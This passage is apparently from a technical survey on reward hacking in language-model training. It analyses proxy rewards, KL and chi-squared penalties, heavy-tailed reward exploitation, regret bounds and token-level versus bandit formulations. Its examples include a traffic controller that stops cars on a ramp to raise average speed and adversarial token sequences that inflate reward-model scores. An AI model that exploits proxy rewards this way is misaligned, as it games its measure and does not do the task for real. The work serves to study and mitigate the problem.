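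The experiments relaxed the assumptions and used simulated, noisy preferences based on total reward. The method's policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, but none of the tasks involved a language model.

### Sampling instead of fixed responses

Deployed models often sample their tokens. The *temperature* T controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0.

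Theorem 2 also covers finite sets of random policies, such as 20 finished models, each with a fixed temperature, from which a developer chooses one. But checking how the rewards rank individual responses is no longer enough, because the developer's choice depends on the models' expected returns. During training, the model can change by small steps in many directions, and a learned proxy is then almost certainly hackable.

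A little randomness can do much more harm when the proxy gives the same score to responses with different true scores. Suppose every model gives some response a probability of at least 0.99. If the responses aa, ab, ba and bb have true scores of 10, 6, 0 and 0 and proxy scores of 10, 9, 0 and 0, any two models that the rewards rank in opposite order differ by at most 0.1 in true return. The difference can be much larger if the true scores are 10, 1, 0 and 0 and the proxy scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A model that writes aa with probability 0.99 and ba with probability 0.01 then has a true return of 9.9 and a proxy return of 0.99. A model that always writes ab has a higher proxy return, 1, but a true return of only 1.

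The proxy does less damage if the developer can vary the randomness in only one way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies families of sampling distributions in which a single number sets how strongly they favour responses with high proxy reward. Such a family is infinite but has no volume, so neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 applies. The paper proves that, under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this number increases.

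For example, in one family of models, the probability of each of four responses is proportional to xʳ, where r is the response's proxy score. All four are equally likely at x = 1. If aa, ab, ba and bb have true scores of 10, 1, 0 and 0 and proxy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, raising x from 1 makes aa and ab more likely, and the true return rises steadily from 2.75 towards 5.5. This pair of scores is unhackable within the family, although it is hackable when models can mix responses freely. If instead the true score is 1 for aa and 0 for the rest, and the proxy score is 1 for aa, 2 for bb and 0 for the rest, the true return rises from 0.25 to about 0.26 and then falls towards 0.

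Sampling also matters when a training algorithm weights prompts unequally. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms for pass/fail rewards maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer to each prompt. For a single prompt, this function ranks policies in the same order as the probability itself. With fixed responses, each probability is 0 or 1, so summing the function over equally frequent prompts still ranks policies by their number of correct answers.

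With several prompts and sampled responses, ranking models by the training objective can give a different order from ranking them by average success rate. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the update formula for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. With many samples per prompt, this update maximises the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the probability of a correct answer. A model that is always correct on one prompt and correct half the time on another scores about 4.71. A model that is correct 80% of the time on both scores about 4.43, although its average success rate is higher, at 80% rather than 75%.

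## Penalties for leaving the reference model

Keeping a model close to its reference model can limit how much true return it loses when trained on the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* derives such a guarantee, using a definition of reward hacking that depends on the reference policy.

Under this definition, a reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that are clearly not proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. A mediocre result doesn't count as reward hacking if it still improves on the reference policy.

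One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. A controller trained to maximise average speed learned to stop a car on an on-ramp, which kept the motorway traffic flowing freely but meant that the drivers behind the stopped car never got to work.

When a language model is treated as a contextual bandit, the correlation is computed over whole responses. In the four-response example, the true reward gives 1 to aa alone, and the proxy gives 1 to aa and 2 to bb. With the current model as the reference, their correlation is only about 0.08, but the proxy qualifies because the correlation is positive. Training that ends at "always bb" is therefore reward hacking, since it lowers the true return from 0.3 to 0.

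### The bound and its proof

The guarantee uses occupancy measures normalised to add up to 1, so that a return is an average reward per step. Let μ be the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence between them is

C = Σ (μ − μ₀)² ÷ μ₀.

Let x be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and let v be the same quantity for the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

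v ≥ (x − √((1 − r²) C)) ÷ r.

The proof is short. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call the results U for the proxy and V for the true reward. The difference D = U − rV then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under the reference policy. Under the new policy, its average is

Σ D (μ − μ₀) = Σ (D √μ₀) × ((μ − μ₀) ÷ √μ₀).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of D under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²)·√C, since Σ D²μ₀ = 1 − r². This average also equals x − rv, and rearranging gives the bound.

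The new policy must never do anything that the reference policy never does. This condition holds if the reference model samples from its full vocabulary, because it then gives every response some probability, but C can still be enormous. If the new policy always writes a response that the reference model writes with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, C is about 10⁵⁰.

A developer who can't observe the true reward can maximise the right-hand side of the bound instead. The reference policy scores zero on this quantity, so the maximising policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

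In the example, one policy writes aa a third of the time and bb otherwise. The bound guarantees that its true return is at least 0.017 higher than the reference model's, and the actual gain is 0.033. For the policy that always writes bb, the bound guarantees only that the true return falls by at most 1.15, although it cannot fall by more than 0.3.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. It is

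v ≥ rx − √((1 − r²)(C − x²)).

For the two policies above, this version gives exactly the gain of 0.033 and the loss of 0.3. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, x > √((1 − r²) C), so the sharper bound estimates the size of a change more accurately but doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policy.

With a single prompt and whole responses as actions, some policy always meets this condition. One such policy comes from multiplying each response's reference probability by 1 + cU, for a small positive number c. The new probabilities add up to 1 because U averages zero. For this policy, x = c and C = c², so the condition becomes 1 > √(1 − r²), which is true for any positive correlation r.

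### Small changes at every step

Developers usually use a simpler penalty, the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* proves that no such penalty gives a general guarantee. The result covers KL, chi-squared and the other f-divergences, and any increasing function of them.

The counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and the proxy reward wrongly scores the bad one higher. At every step in the good state, the agent either stays or moves permanently to the bad state. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step, and a second policy leaves with probability 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.004 in the good state and zero in the bad one, but the agent's share of discounted time in the good state falls from about a half to a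 third. If the leaving probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the average divergence approaches zero as γ approaches 1, while the share of time in the good state still falls by about the same amount.

Tree structure alone does not rule this out. If a model writes *a* until it switches permanently to *b*, with a reward at every token, the same counterexample becomes an endless token-level MDP in which no prefix recurs.

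This problem does not arise in a contextual bandit. Both policies receive the same distribution of prompts, so the prompt probabilities cancel in the ratio μ ÷ μ₀, leaving the ratio of response probabilities. The divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the average divergence between response distributions, and a suitably scaled chi-squared penalty on responses provides the guarantee.

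### Glucose control and language models

One experiment in *Correlated Proxies* simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose, the true reward measures health risk, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves glucose far outside the healthy range.

For RLHF, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

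| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, occupancy measures | −47.6 | Not run |
| KL, occupancy measures | −48.9 | Not run |
| Chi-squared, action probabilities | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, action probabilities | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |

In glucose control, only the occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy. In RLHF, the researchers tested only action penalties, because the two kinds coincide in a bandit. They expect the two to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The RLHF results therefore compare chi-squared with KL and provide no evidence about how occupancy penalties differ from action penalties.

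The gap of 0.13 between the best chi-squared and KL results is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The stronger evidence for chi-squared is that it was easier to tune. It beat the reference model at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, covering a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. The researchers also chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. The 8-billion-parameter model is itself an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, and the researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

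Occupancy penalties are harder to compute in most environments. *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to estimate μ ÷ μ₀ from samples. Liu and colleagues found that some of the resulting policies still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reaches, because the discriminator had received too little training. More training reduced these visits. A language model needs no discriminator, because the ratio for any prefix is the product of the token-probability ratios along it.

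### Do the penalties coincide token by token?

*Correlated Proxies* also argues that the two KL penalties are equal when each token is a separate action. This depends on how we treat discounting and the end of the response.

The log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses from the new model π gives

KL(whole responses) = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H,

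where H is the response length and d_k is the expected KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for token k, over the prefixes that π writes. Penalising every token's divergence equally is therefore the same as penalising the KL divergence between response distributions.

The normalised token occupancy measure gives a different sum. Its entry for a prefix and next token is 1/H times the probability that a response begins that way. The divergence between two such measures is the average, over k from 1 to H, of the divergence between the two distributions of the first k tokens. By the same argument as before, the divergence for the first k tokens is d₁ + … + d_k. The term d₁ appears in all H of these sums, d₂ in H − 1 of them, and d_H in only one, so

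KL(token occupancies) = Σ d_k × (H − k + 1) ÷ H.

In a 100-token response, a penalty on token-occupancy divergence weights a change to the first token's probabilities 100 times as heavily as an equal change to the last token's. For a smaller example, suppose responses have two tokens, each *a* or *b*, and the reference model writes all four possible responses equally often. One policy always writes *a* first and then chooses at random. Another chooses the first token at random and always writes *a* second. Both have a whole-response KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the reference, but the token-occupancy divergence is 0.69 for the first policy and 0.35 for the second.

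The equality between the two penalties in *Correlated Proxies* holds for infinite episodes with a discount γ below 1. In that case, the share of the occupancy measure at or after step i, counting from zero, is γⁱ. The discounted sum of action divergences also weights step i by γⁱ, so the penalties match. With a fixed length and no discount, the sum weights every token equally, but the share of the occupancy measure at or after each token falls steadily towards the end.

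The proof also removes a factor of 1 − γ from the action penalty, turning an average over steps into a sum. This is why the equality doesn't contradict the counterexample with the good and bad states. At γ = 0.99, the sum is 100 times the average, and it doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1.

One plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies across tokens, so the divergence between whole responses can be much larger than the sum of the token divergences. If the divergence is 0.01 at every prefix, the sum over a thousand tokens is 10, but the divergence between whole responses is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. A developer who replaces the whole-response penalty with a sum of token penalties may be using a far weaker penalty. The RLHF experiments avoided this problem by computing their penalties from the probabilities of whole responses.

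### A correlation of 0.96 between unrelated scores

Whether a score meets the definition of a proxy also depends on whether generation is described as a token-level MDP or a contextual bandit. Suppose every response has 100 tokens, and the true and proxy scores are independent, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. The proxy then carries no information about the true reward, and their correlation over whole responses is 0.

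If each score is given as a reward at the last token and the correlation is computed over token steps, both rewards are 0 at 99% of the steps. Each has a mean of 0.05, and the mean of their product is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. The mean square of each reward is 0.01 × 26 = 0.26, so the variance is 0.26 − 0.05² = 0.2575. The correlation is therefore 0.2475 ÷ 0.2575, or about 0.96, but only because both rewards arrive at the last token.

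| Rewards compared | Correlation over responses | Correlation over token steps |
|---|---|---|
| The four-response example | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Independent scores, 100 tokens | 0 | 0.96 |
| Proxy score equal to 10 minus the true score, 100 tokens | −1 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the proxy ranks all responses in exactly the wrong order, yet it qualifies as strongly correlated at the token level.

The lower bound remains true, but it then guarantees no gain. In the case of independent scores, let X be the chi-squared divergence between the new and old response distributions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average proxy score can rise by at most √X. Dividing by the 100 steps and by the standard deviation, √0.2575, gives x ≤ 0.0197√X. The token-occupancy divergence C is the average, over k from 1 to 100, of the divergence for the first k tokens. The last term is X, so C is at least X/100. With r = 0.96,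 the penalty √((1 − r²) C) is therefore at least 0.0276√X. This exceeds the proxy gain, so the bound is negative for every policy that changes the response distribution.

Even a useful proxy can fail this test. With the same means and standard deviations, the token-level bound can be positive only if the correlation over responses is above about 0.5. In the four-response example, the token-level bound is never positive, although the bandit bound guarantees an improvement for the policy that writes aa a third of the time.

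In the 100-token example, subtracting 5 from both scores brings the token-level correlation back to 0 without changing the ranking of policies. When scores are centred this way, the correlation over token steps always equals the correlation over responses. The token-level bound is still no better than the bandit bound, because its penalty also counts changes to the distribution of earlier tokens.

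The bandit has the same weakness when there are several prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and both rewards average 0 on the first prompt and 10 on the second. Within each prompt, the two scores are again independent with standard deviation 1. The correlation over all responses is 25/26, or about 0.96, but it comes entirely from the difference between prompts, which the model doesn't control. The correlation may also be partly arbitrary, because human comparisons don't determine the constant added to a reward for each prompt.

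*Correlated Proxies* shows that the bound isn't always useful. For every r between 0 and 1, it constructs a case where some policy improves both returns but the bound is never positive. These constructions have two or three starting states and one decision in each, so they are contextual bandits with two or three prompts. Part of the proxy's variation is between prompts, and no policy can exploit that part.

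The remedy is to adjust both rewards before computing the correlation, by subtracting each reward's average for each prompt under the reference model. Multiplying response probabilities by 1 + cU then gives a valid policy for every prompt, and the bound can be positive whenever the remaining correlation is positive.

### When rare responses have extreme scores

The KL penalty has another weakness, which doesn't depend on correlation. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy returns are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy return and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

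For a single decision, the proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies, and scales down the probabilities of the rest. This adds about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

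Suppose scores under the reference model average 0 and exceed t with probability 1/t³ when t is large. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average and produces a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds at least about 10, but the KL divergence is 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence is larger in the second case, at about 10⁸ compared with 10⁵ in the first.

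Kwa and colleagues extend the result to an MDP under two conditions: transitions are deterministic, and the return depends only on the final state. The proof gives each complete trajectory a new probability according to its return, then constructs a policy that produces the new distribution. Its steps use the conditions as follows:

- Every trajectory with the same return has its probability multiplied by the same factor. The KL divergence between trajectory distributions therefore equals the divergence between return distributions, which the single-decision result makes small. This step needs neither condition.
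- The policy chooses each action with its conditional probability under the new distribution, given the current state. In a general MDP, the right probability could depend on the route to that state. Because the return depends only on the final state, all routes to a state have the same prospects, and the policy can ignore the route.
- With deterministic transitions, a trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities, so the policy controls it completely. If the environment were random, the new distribution might require better luck, which no policy can supply. Determinism also makes the trajectory divergence equal to the sum of the action divergences, which is what the penalty measures.

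The token tree meets both conditions, even if individual tokens earn rewards. In the bandit with a single prompt, there is one action and the extension is unnecessary, so the theorem is the same under both descriptions. An occupancy-based KL penalty doesn't help either, since its token weights are at most 1 and it is never larger than the whole-response penalty.

If true scores are light-tailed under the reference model, a KL divergence near zero keeps their average near its original value. The proxy return can still grow without limit, even though the model is hardly better than before.

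A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many responses, so its scores are bounded and the theorem never applies exactly. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Without a length limit, the heavy-tail condition can hold exactly, for instance if responses continue with a fixed probability at each token and a response's score grows with the square of its length.

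They also show only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. In 2024 they examined two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 samples from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

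Light-tailed error alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but they think independence fails in practice. In one of their examples, the error is normally distributed when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all responses with extremely high proxy rewards then have a true reward of at most 1, although true rewards have no upper limit.

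Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token sequences that could be meaningless as text. With a KL penalty, scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This shows that a trained attacker can produce extreme scores, but it measures the tail after training, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the reference model.

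Zhang and colleagues recommend Rényi divergences, a family that approaches KL at order 1 and equals log(1 + C) at order 2, where C is the chi-squared divergence. They prove that bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones. When the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference model, Cauchy–Schwarz gives a simpler bound of √C standard deviations on the gain. Neither result guarantees that the true return improves.

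In their attack experiment, Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 kept the two reward models' scores rising together until they levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they made a proxy's tails heavier by raising its scores to powers of 6 to 10. But every run used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as the KL divergence. Some of the added stability may therefore come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its shape.

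## Regret from a wrong reward and regret while learning

A policy's regret is the difference between the best policy's expected true return and its own. Researchers use the word for two different problems. In one, a developer trains a model on a fixed proxy reward, and regret is the true return that the finished model loses. In the other, a learner starts without knowing the reward and improves by trying responses and getting feedback, and regret is the total loss over all its attempts.

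In the four-response model, let the true score be 1 for aa and 0 for the rest. A learner with exact feedback can try each response once, lose 3 in total, and write aa from then on. A model that maximises the proxy with scores of 1 for aa and 2 for bb always writes bb and loses 1 on every response.

### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the proxy score of every response is within e of its true score. The proxy return of the truly best policy is then at most e below its true return. The policy that does best on the proxy has a proxy return at least that high, and its true return is at most e below its proxy return, so its regret is at most 2e.

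The loss can be twice the proxy's largest error. If the responses aa and bb have true scores of 1 and 0 and the proxy gives both 0.5, each proxy score is off by only 0.5, but training may settle on bb and lose 1.

Adding the same number to all proxy scores for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, so we can choose the number that makes e smallest. For a single prompt, the bound then equals the largest error minus the smallest. For the proxy that gives 1 to aa and 2 to bb, the bound is 2, twice the actual regret. For true scores of 10, 6, 0 and 0 and proxy scores of 10, 9, 0 and 0, the bound is 3, although the regret is 0 because both rewards have the same best response. The bound limits the size of the regret, which hackability doesn't measure. Nearly every learned proxy is hackable, but the regret is small if the proxy's errors are small on every response.

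The same 2e appears in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which studies RLHF with reward models that are weighted sums of known features. If the best such model is still wrong by up to e on some responses, the paper's bound on the final loss includes a term of 2e that more preference data does not remove.

If the proxy is instead within e of the true reward on every *token*, the errors in a response of H tokens can add up to He, and the regret can reach 2He. An error of 0.01 per token allows a regret of up to 20 over a thousand tokens. The bound is also 2He in the bandit description, because the same proxy scores whole responses with an error of up to He.

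When two responses begin with the same tokens, the proxy makes the same errors on those tokens, and the errors cancel when we compare the responses. If the response with the highest proxy reward first differs from the best response at token 901 of 1,000, only errors on the last 100 tokens of each response contribute to the regret, which is at most 200e.

The token bound can also be far higher than the actual regret. The shaped rewards in the earlier example differ from the original ones by up to 5 per token, which gives a bound of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. But every response has the same total reward under both, so the regret is 0.

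### Errors that an average hides

Developers can't check the score of every response, so they measure the proxy's average error on a sample, often one written by the reference model. Suppose true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy matches them for every response but one. That response has a true score of 0, a proxy score of 100 and a probability of one in a million under the reference model. It adds only 0.0001 to the average error, and a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always writes this response, so it has the largest possible regret.

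A KL penalty helps only if it is very strong. With a penalty strength β of 10, the best penalised policy writes the faulty response about 2% of the time, but at β = 5 it does so more than 99% of the time. The change happens around β = 100 ÷ ln(1,000,000) ≈ 7.2. A penalty of that strength also blocks most useful learning, because a response that scores 1 gains only about 15% in probability relative to one that scores 0.

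More data would eventually reveal this error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a problem that remains even with unlimited data. If a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's responses may fit the trained model's responses badly.

For example, suppose a reward model's score depends only on the first of two tokens. The true scores are 1 for aa, 0 for ab, and 0.4 for both ba and bb. If the starting model follows *a* with another *a* only 20% of the time, the least-squares fit gives 0.2 to an opening *a* and 0.4 to an opening *b*. Training then favours *b* and reaches a true score of 0.4, when it could have reached 1. If the starting model had followed *a* with another *a* often enough, the fit would have favoured *a*.

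### Coverage when the state is a prefix

*Coverage* measures how far a policy can stray from the data, as the largest ratio of the probability the policy gives an outcome to the probability the data-collecting policy gives it. A policy's expected error is at most its coverage times the average error in the data. The policy that always writes the faulty response has a coverage of a million, and the average error is 0.0001, so the bound is 100, which is exactly the policy's expected error.

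We can compare two policies by the probabilities they give to complete episodes, or to taking a given action in a given state at a given step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the largest per-step ratio of these probabilities never exceeds the largest ratio for complete episodes. This is because many episodes may pass through the same state and action, and the ratio for all of them together cannot exceed the largest individual ratio among them.

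The difference can be exponential. Suppose the data-collecting policy chooses between *a* and *b* at random for 20 steps, and the target policy always chooses *a*. If the state is only the step number, the data contain *a* half the time at every step, so per-step coverage is 2. If the state is the prefix, the target policy's last action completes a string of 20 *a*'s, which has probability 1/2²⁰ in the data. Per-step coverage is then 2²⁰, about a million, the same as for whole episodes.

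The choices are the same in both cases, and only the record of them differs. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) makes this point in general, treating tree structure as a property of the state representation and not of chance.

For text, the last prefix and token together identify the whole response, so per-step coverage always equals whole-response coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss DPO. The bandit has the same coverage because its only action is the whole response.

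This changes what their main theorem is worth. It concerns a learner that sees only the total reward of each episode and uses the totals to fit a reward for individual steps. With n episodes of H steps, totals between 0 and 1, and N candidate reward functions that include the true one, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log N ÷ n),

where C is per-step coverage. This is surprising for a general MDP, because errors at different steps could cancel in the data but not under the new policy. The proof uses states that the data policy visits often. Episodes reach such a state by different routes and leave it by different routes, and the two are independent given the state. If the errors before or after the state varied a lot, the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. Small errors in the totals therefore force the errors on each side to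 be stable.

In a tree, only one route leads to each prefix, so the error before it is a single number. The theorem still holds, but it no longer replaces a large coverage ratio with a small one. Applying it to the bandit gives a better bound, because coverage is the same and H is 1, which removes the factor of H^(3/2) (about 89 for 20 steps and 32,000 for a thousand tokens).

The ratio of the two policies' next-token probabilities at a given prefix does stay small in a tree, and in the 20-step example it is 2 everywhere. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that the running time of its algorithm can depend on this ratio instead of the whole-response one. The algorithm has to return to prefixes it has already visited, which is easy for text because software can save a prefix and continue from it. The result also requires the best penalised policy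 to have a specific log-linear form at the token level, which substantially restricts how the reward can depend on tokens.

### The price of searching all responses

The usual aim for a learner that improves through feedback is total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that average regret per round goes to zero. With K unrelated actions and noisy feedback, worst-case regret is at least on the order of √(KT) once T exceeds K, and before that it can grow in proportion to T.

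Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, apply this to text. Their learner writes a response one token at a time, cannot take a token back, and receives a noisy score when the response is complete. For a fixed prompt, n possible tokens and a maximum length of L, they prove that worst-case regret is at least of the order of

min(√(nᴸT), T).

With a vocabulary of two tokens and a length of 20, the learner may make little progress for the first million rounds. With 128,000 tokens and a length of ten, that could last about 10⁵¹ rounds. Writing token by token doesn't help, because the learner gets no information until the end of the response.

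They also let the prompt change and assume that each score is a weighted sum of known features. Worst-case regret is still at least on the order of T(1 − 1/2ᴸ⁻²), nearly the whole available reward. This seems to conflict with standard results on linear bandits, where regret depends on the number of features, not the number of actions. But the standard algorithms compare all the actions before choosing one, so the negative result must rely either on an enormous number of features or on a learner that can't examine every response before committing to its first token, a limitation that always applies to real text.

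*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a positive result for general MDPs with feedback only at the end. The number of episodes its algorithm needs grows in proportion to *coverability*, which measures how poorly even the best possible data would cover all the policies under consideration. In the 20-step example, coverability is 2 if the state is the step number. If the state is the prefix, it is 2²⁰, because each response needs its own share of the data. The positive and negative results therefore agree about text. Coverability becomes manageable if the learner considers few policies. For example, a thousand policies that each write one fixed response give a coverability of at most a thousand.

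### Extra feedback on every token

*DPO Meets PPO* argues that the token-level MDP makes the search for the best response much faster. In its Proposition 3.2, the reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that a strong language model assigns to it, and the score of a response is the sum of these rewards. The learner searches for the response that is most probable under the strong model. Let A be the number of possible tokens and p the probability of that response.

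A learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all Aᴴ responses. According to *DPO Meets PPO*, a learner that also sees each token's reward needs at most the smaller of A/p and Aᴴ samples. (The paper writes p as A^(−ξ), so A/p is A^(ξ+1).) The token rewards are log probabilities, which are never positive, so the running score never rises as a response gets longer. Once it drops below log p, no continuation can be the best response, and the learner can discard them all.

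The method works, but the proposition's sample count is too low. The proof bounds the number of prefixes at which the running score first drops below log p, without accounting for the fact that this can happen at any of H positions. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, responses are 60 tokens long, and the strong model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at every step of the best response. Then p is about 0.55, and by the proposition, fewer than four samples should be enough. But after one wrong token, the remaining rewards in that sample carry no information about the rest of the best response, so in the worst case each sample reveals only one more correct token and the search takes about 60 samples.

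A safe bound is H × A/p, because at each position at most 1/p prefixes have probability p or more, and each has A possible next tokens. With this correction, token rewards still give an exponential advantage. In the example, the bound is about 220 samples, compared with 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, without token rewards.

The only difference between the two learners is that one receives more feedback. Both choose from the same tokens in the same tree, yet the paper presents the result as an advantage of the MDP formulation over the bandit. With the usual reward, which is zero until the last token, a learner in the token-level MDP receives the same feedback as a bandit learner and may again need Aᴴ samples.

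Feedback on every token isn't enough by itself either. If token rewards could be any numbers, any untried response could have a large reward at its last token, so the learner could never safely discard a prefix. The learner needs a guarantee that the rewards are log-probabilities, or at least that later tokens can't make up for a low running score.

Chen and colleagues find a similar gap between feedback at every step and feedback at the end. Their example is a two-step MDP with known transitions and a reward that depends on d unknown parameters. When the learner sees the reward at each step, existing algorithms come within ε of the best return after roughly d²/ε² episodes. When it sees only the total reward at the end of each episode, the number of episodes any learner needs grows exponentially with d. The MDP is the same in both cases, so the gap is due to the feedback alone. This result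 is consistent with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, because that theorem assumes that the data already cover the policies of interest, while here the learner has to find informative episodes itself.

Chen and colleagues also connect the two kinds of regret. A natural way to learn from totals is to fit a reward model first and then explore where it predicts high returns. They show that a poor early fit can keep this learner collecting episodes that never correct the fit, and that in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together.

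### Assumptions about partial responses

Shin and colleagues escape their own lower bound with an assumption about how scores change as text grows. They call it *diminishing distance with more commons*. If two texts of equal length receive the same next token, the difference between their scores must not increase:

|u(y followed by t) − u(z followed by t)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|.

With a fixed prompt and a slight variant of this assumption, they prove a regret of order nLT^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3). The factor nL replaces nᴸ, so with two tokens and a length of 20, the factor is 40 instead of about a million. The algorithm builds a response one token at a time. At each position, it tries every possible next token, ends the response there, submits the result many times, and keeps the token with the best average score. Because it submits prefixes as short responses, it needs no separate reward for each token.

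The assumption is hard to accept for factual text. "7 is" and "8 is" are equally good beginnings, so their scores should be about equal. Adding "prime" makes one sentence true and the other false, so the difference between their scores grows from about zero to the full value of a correct answer.

Shin and colleagues tested the assumption with text from two datasets, one about truthfulness and one about helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's internal representations of two texts tended to be closer when the texts shared more final tokens. But they measured distances between representations, not differences in people's ratings, and they reported averages, while the theorem needs the inequality to hold for every pair. The speed-up follows from the assumption, which neither the MDP nor the bandit description of text generation implies.

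### What known transitions contribute

The token-level description does bring some simplifications. Appending a token is deterministic, so the best return available after choosing a token equals that token's reward plus the best return available from the next prefix. Chen and colleagues sum this equation over an episode to express the total reward as a sum of differences between value estimates. Their algorithm for deterministic MDPs can therefore fit those estimates directly to the observed totals, which avoids a difficult nested optimisation and a technical assumption that their general algorithm needs. This makes the computation easier, but the learner still has to search the same number of responses.

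Nika and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in a contextual bandit and in deterministic MDPs. In the bandit, with n preference comparisons and a reward model with d_R features, their bound on RLHF's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d_R/n), apart from the effect of the KL penalty. With the best penalty strength, their bound for DPO shrinks in proportion to √(d_P/n), where d_P is the number of features in the policy. If the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward model, DPO's bound is ten times as large. They get the same rates for deterministic MDPs by replacing the features of a response with the discounted sum of the features of its steps.

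For text, the RLHF half of this result needs no new theorem, because if token rewards are weighted sums of features, we can add up each feature over the response and get a bandit with the same d_R. The DPO half fits text less well because it assumes a log-linear formula for the whole occupancy measure. In the two-token tree, most parameter settings of such a formula break the rule that links the entries for aa and ab to the entry for a first *a*, so they don't correspond to any policy. Nika and colleagues expect RLHF to have a larger advantage in MDPs, where a simple reward may still require a complicated policy. That may also be true of text, but rewriting a bandit as a tree doesn't simplify the reward or complicate the policy.

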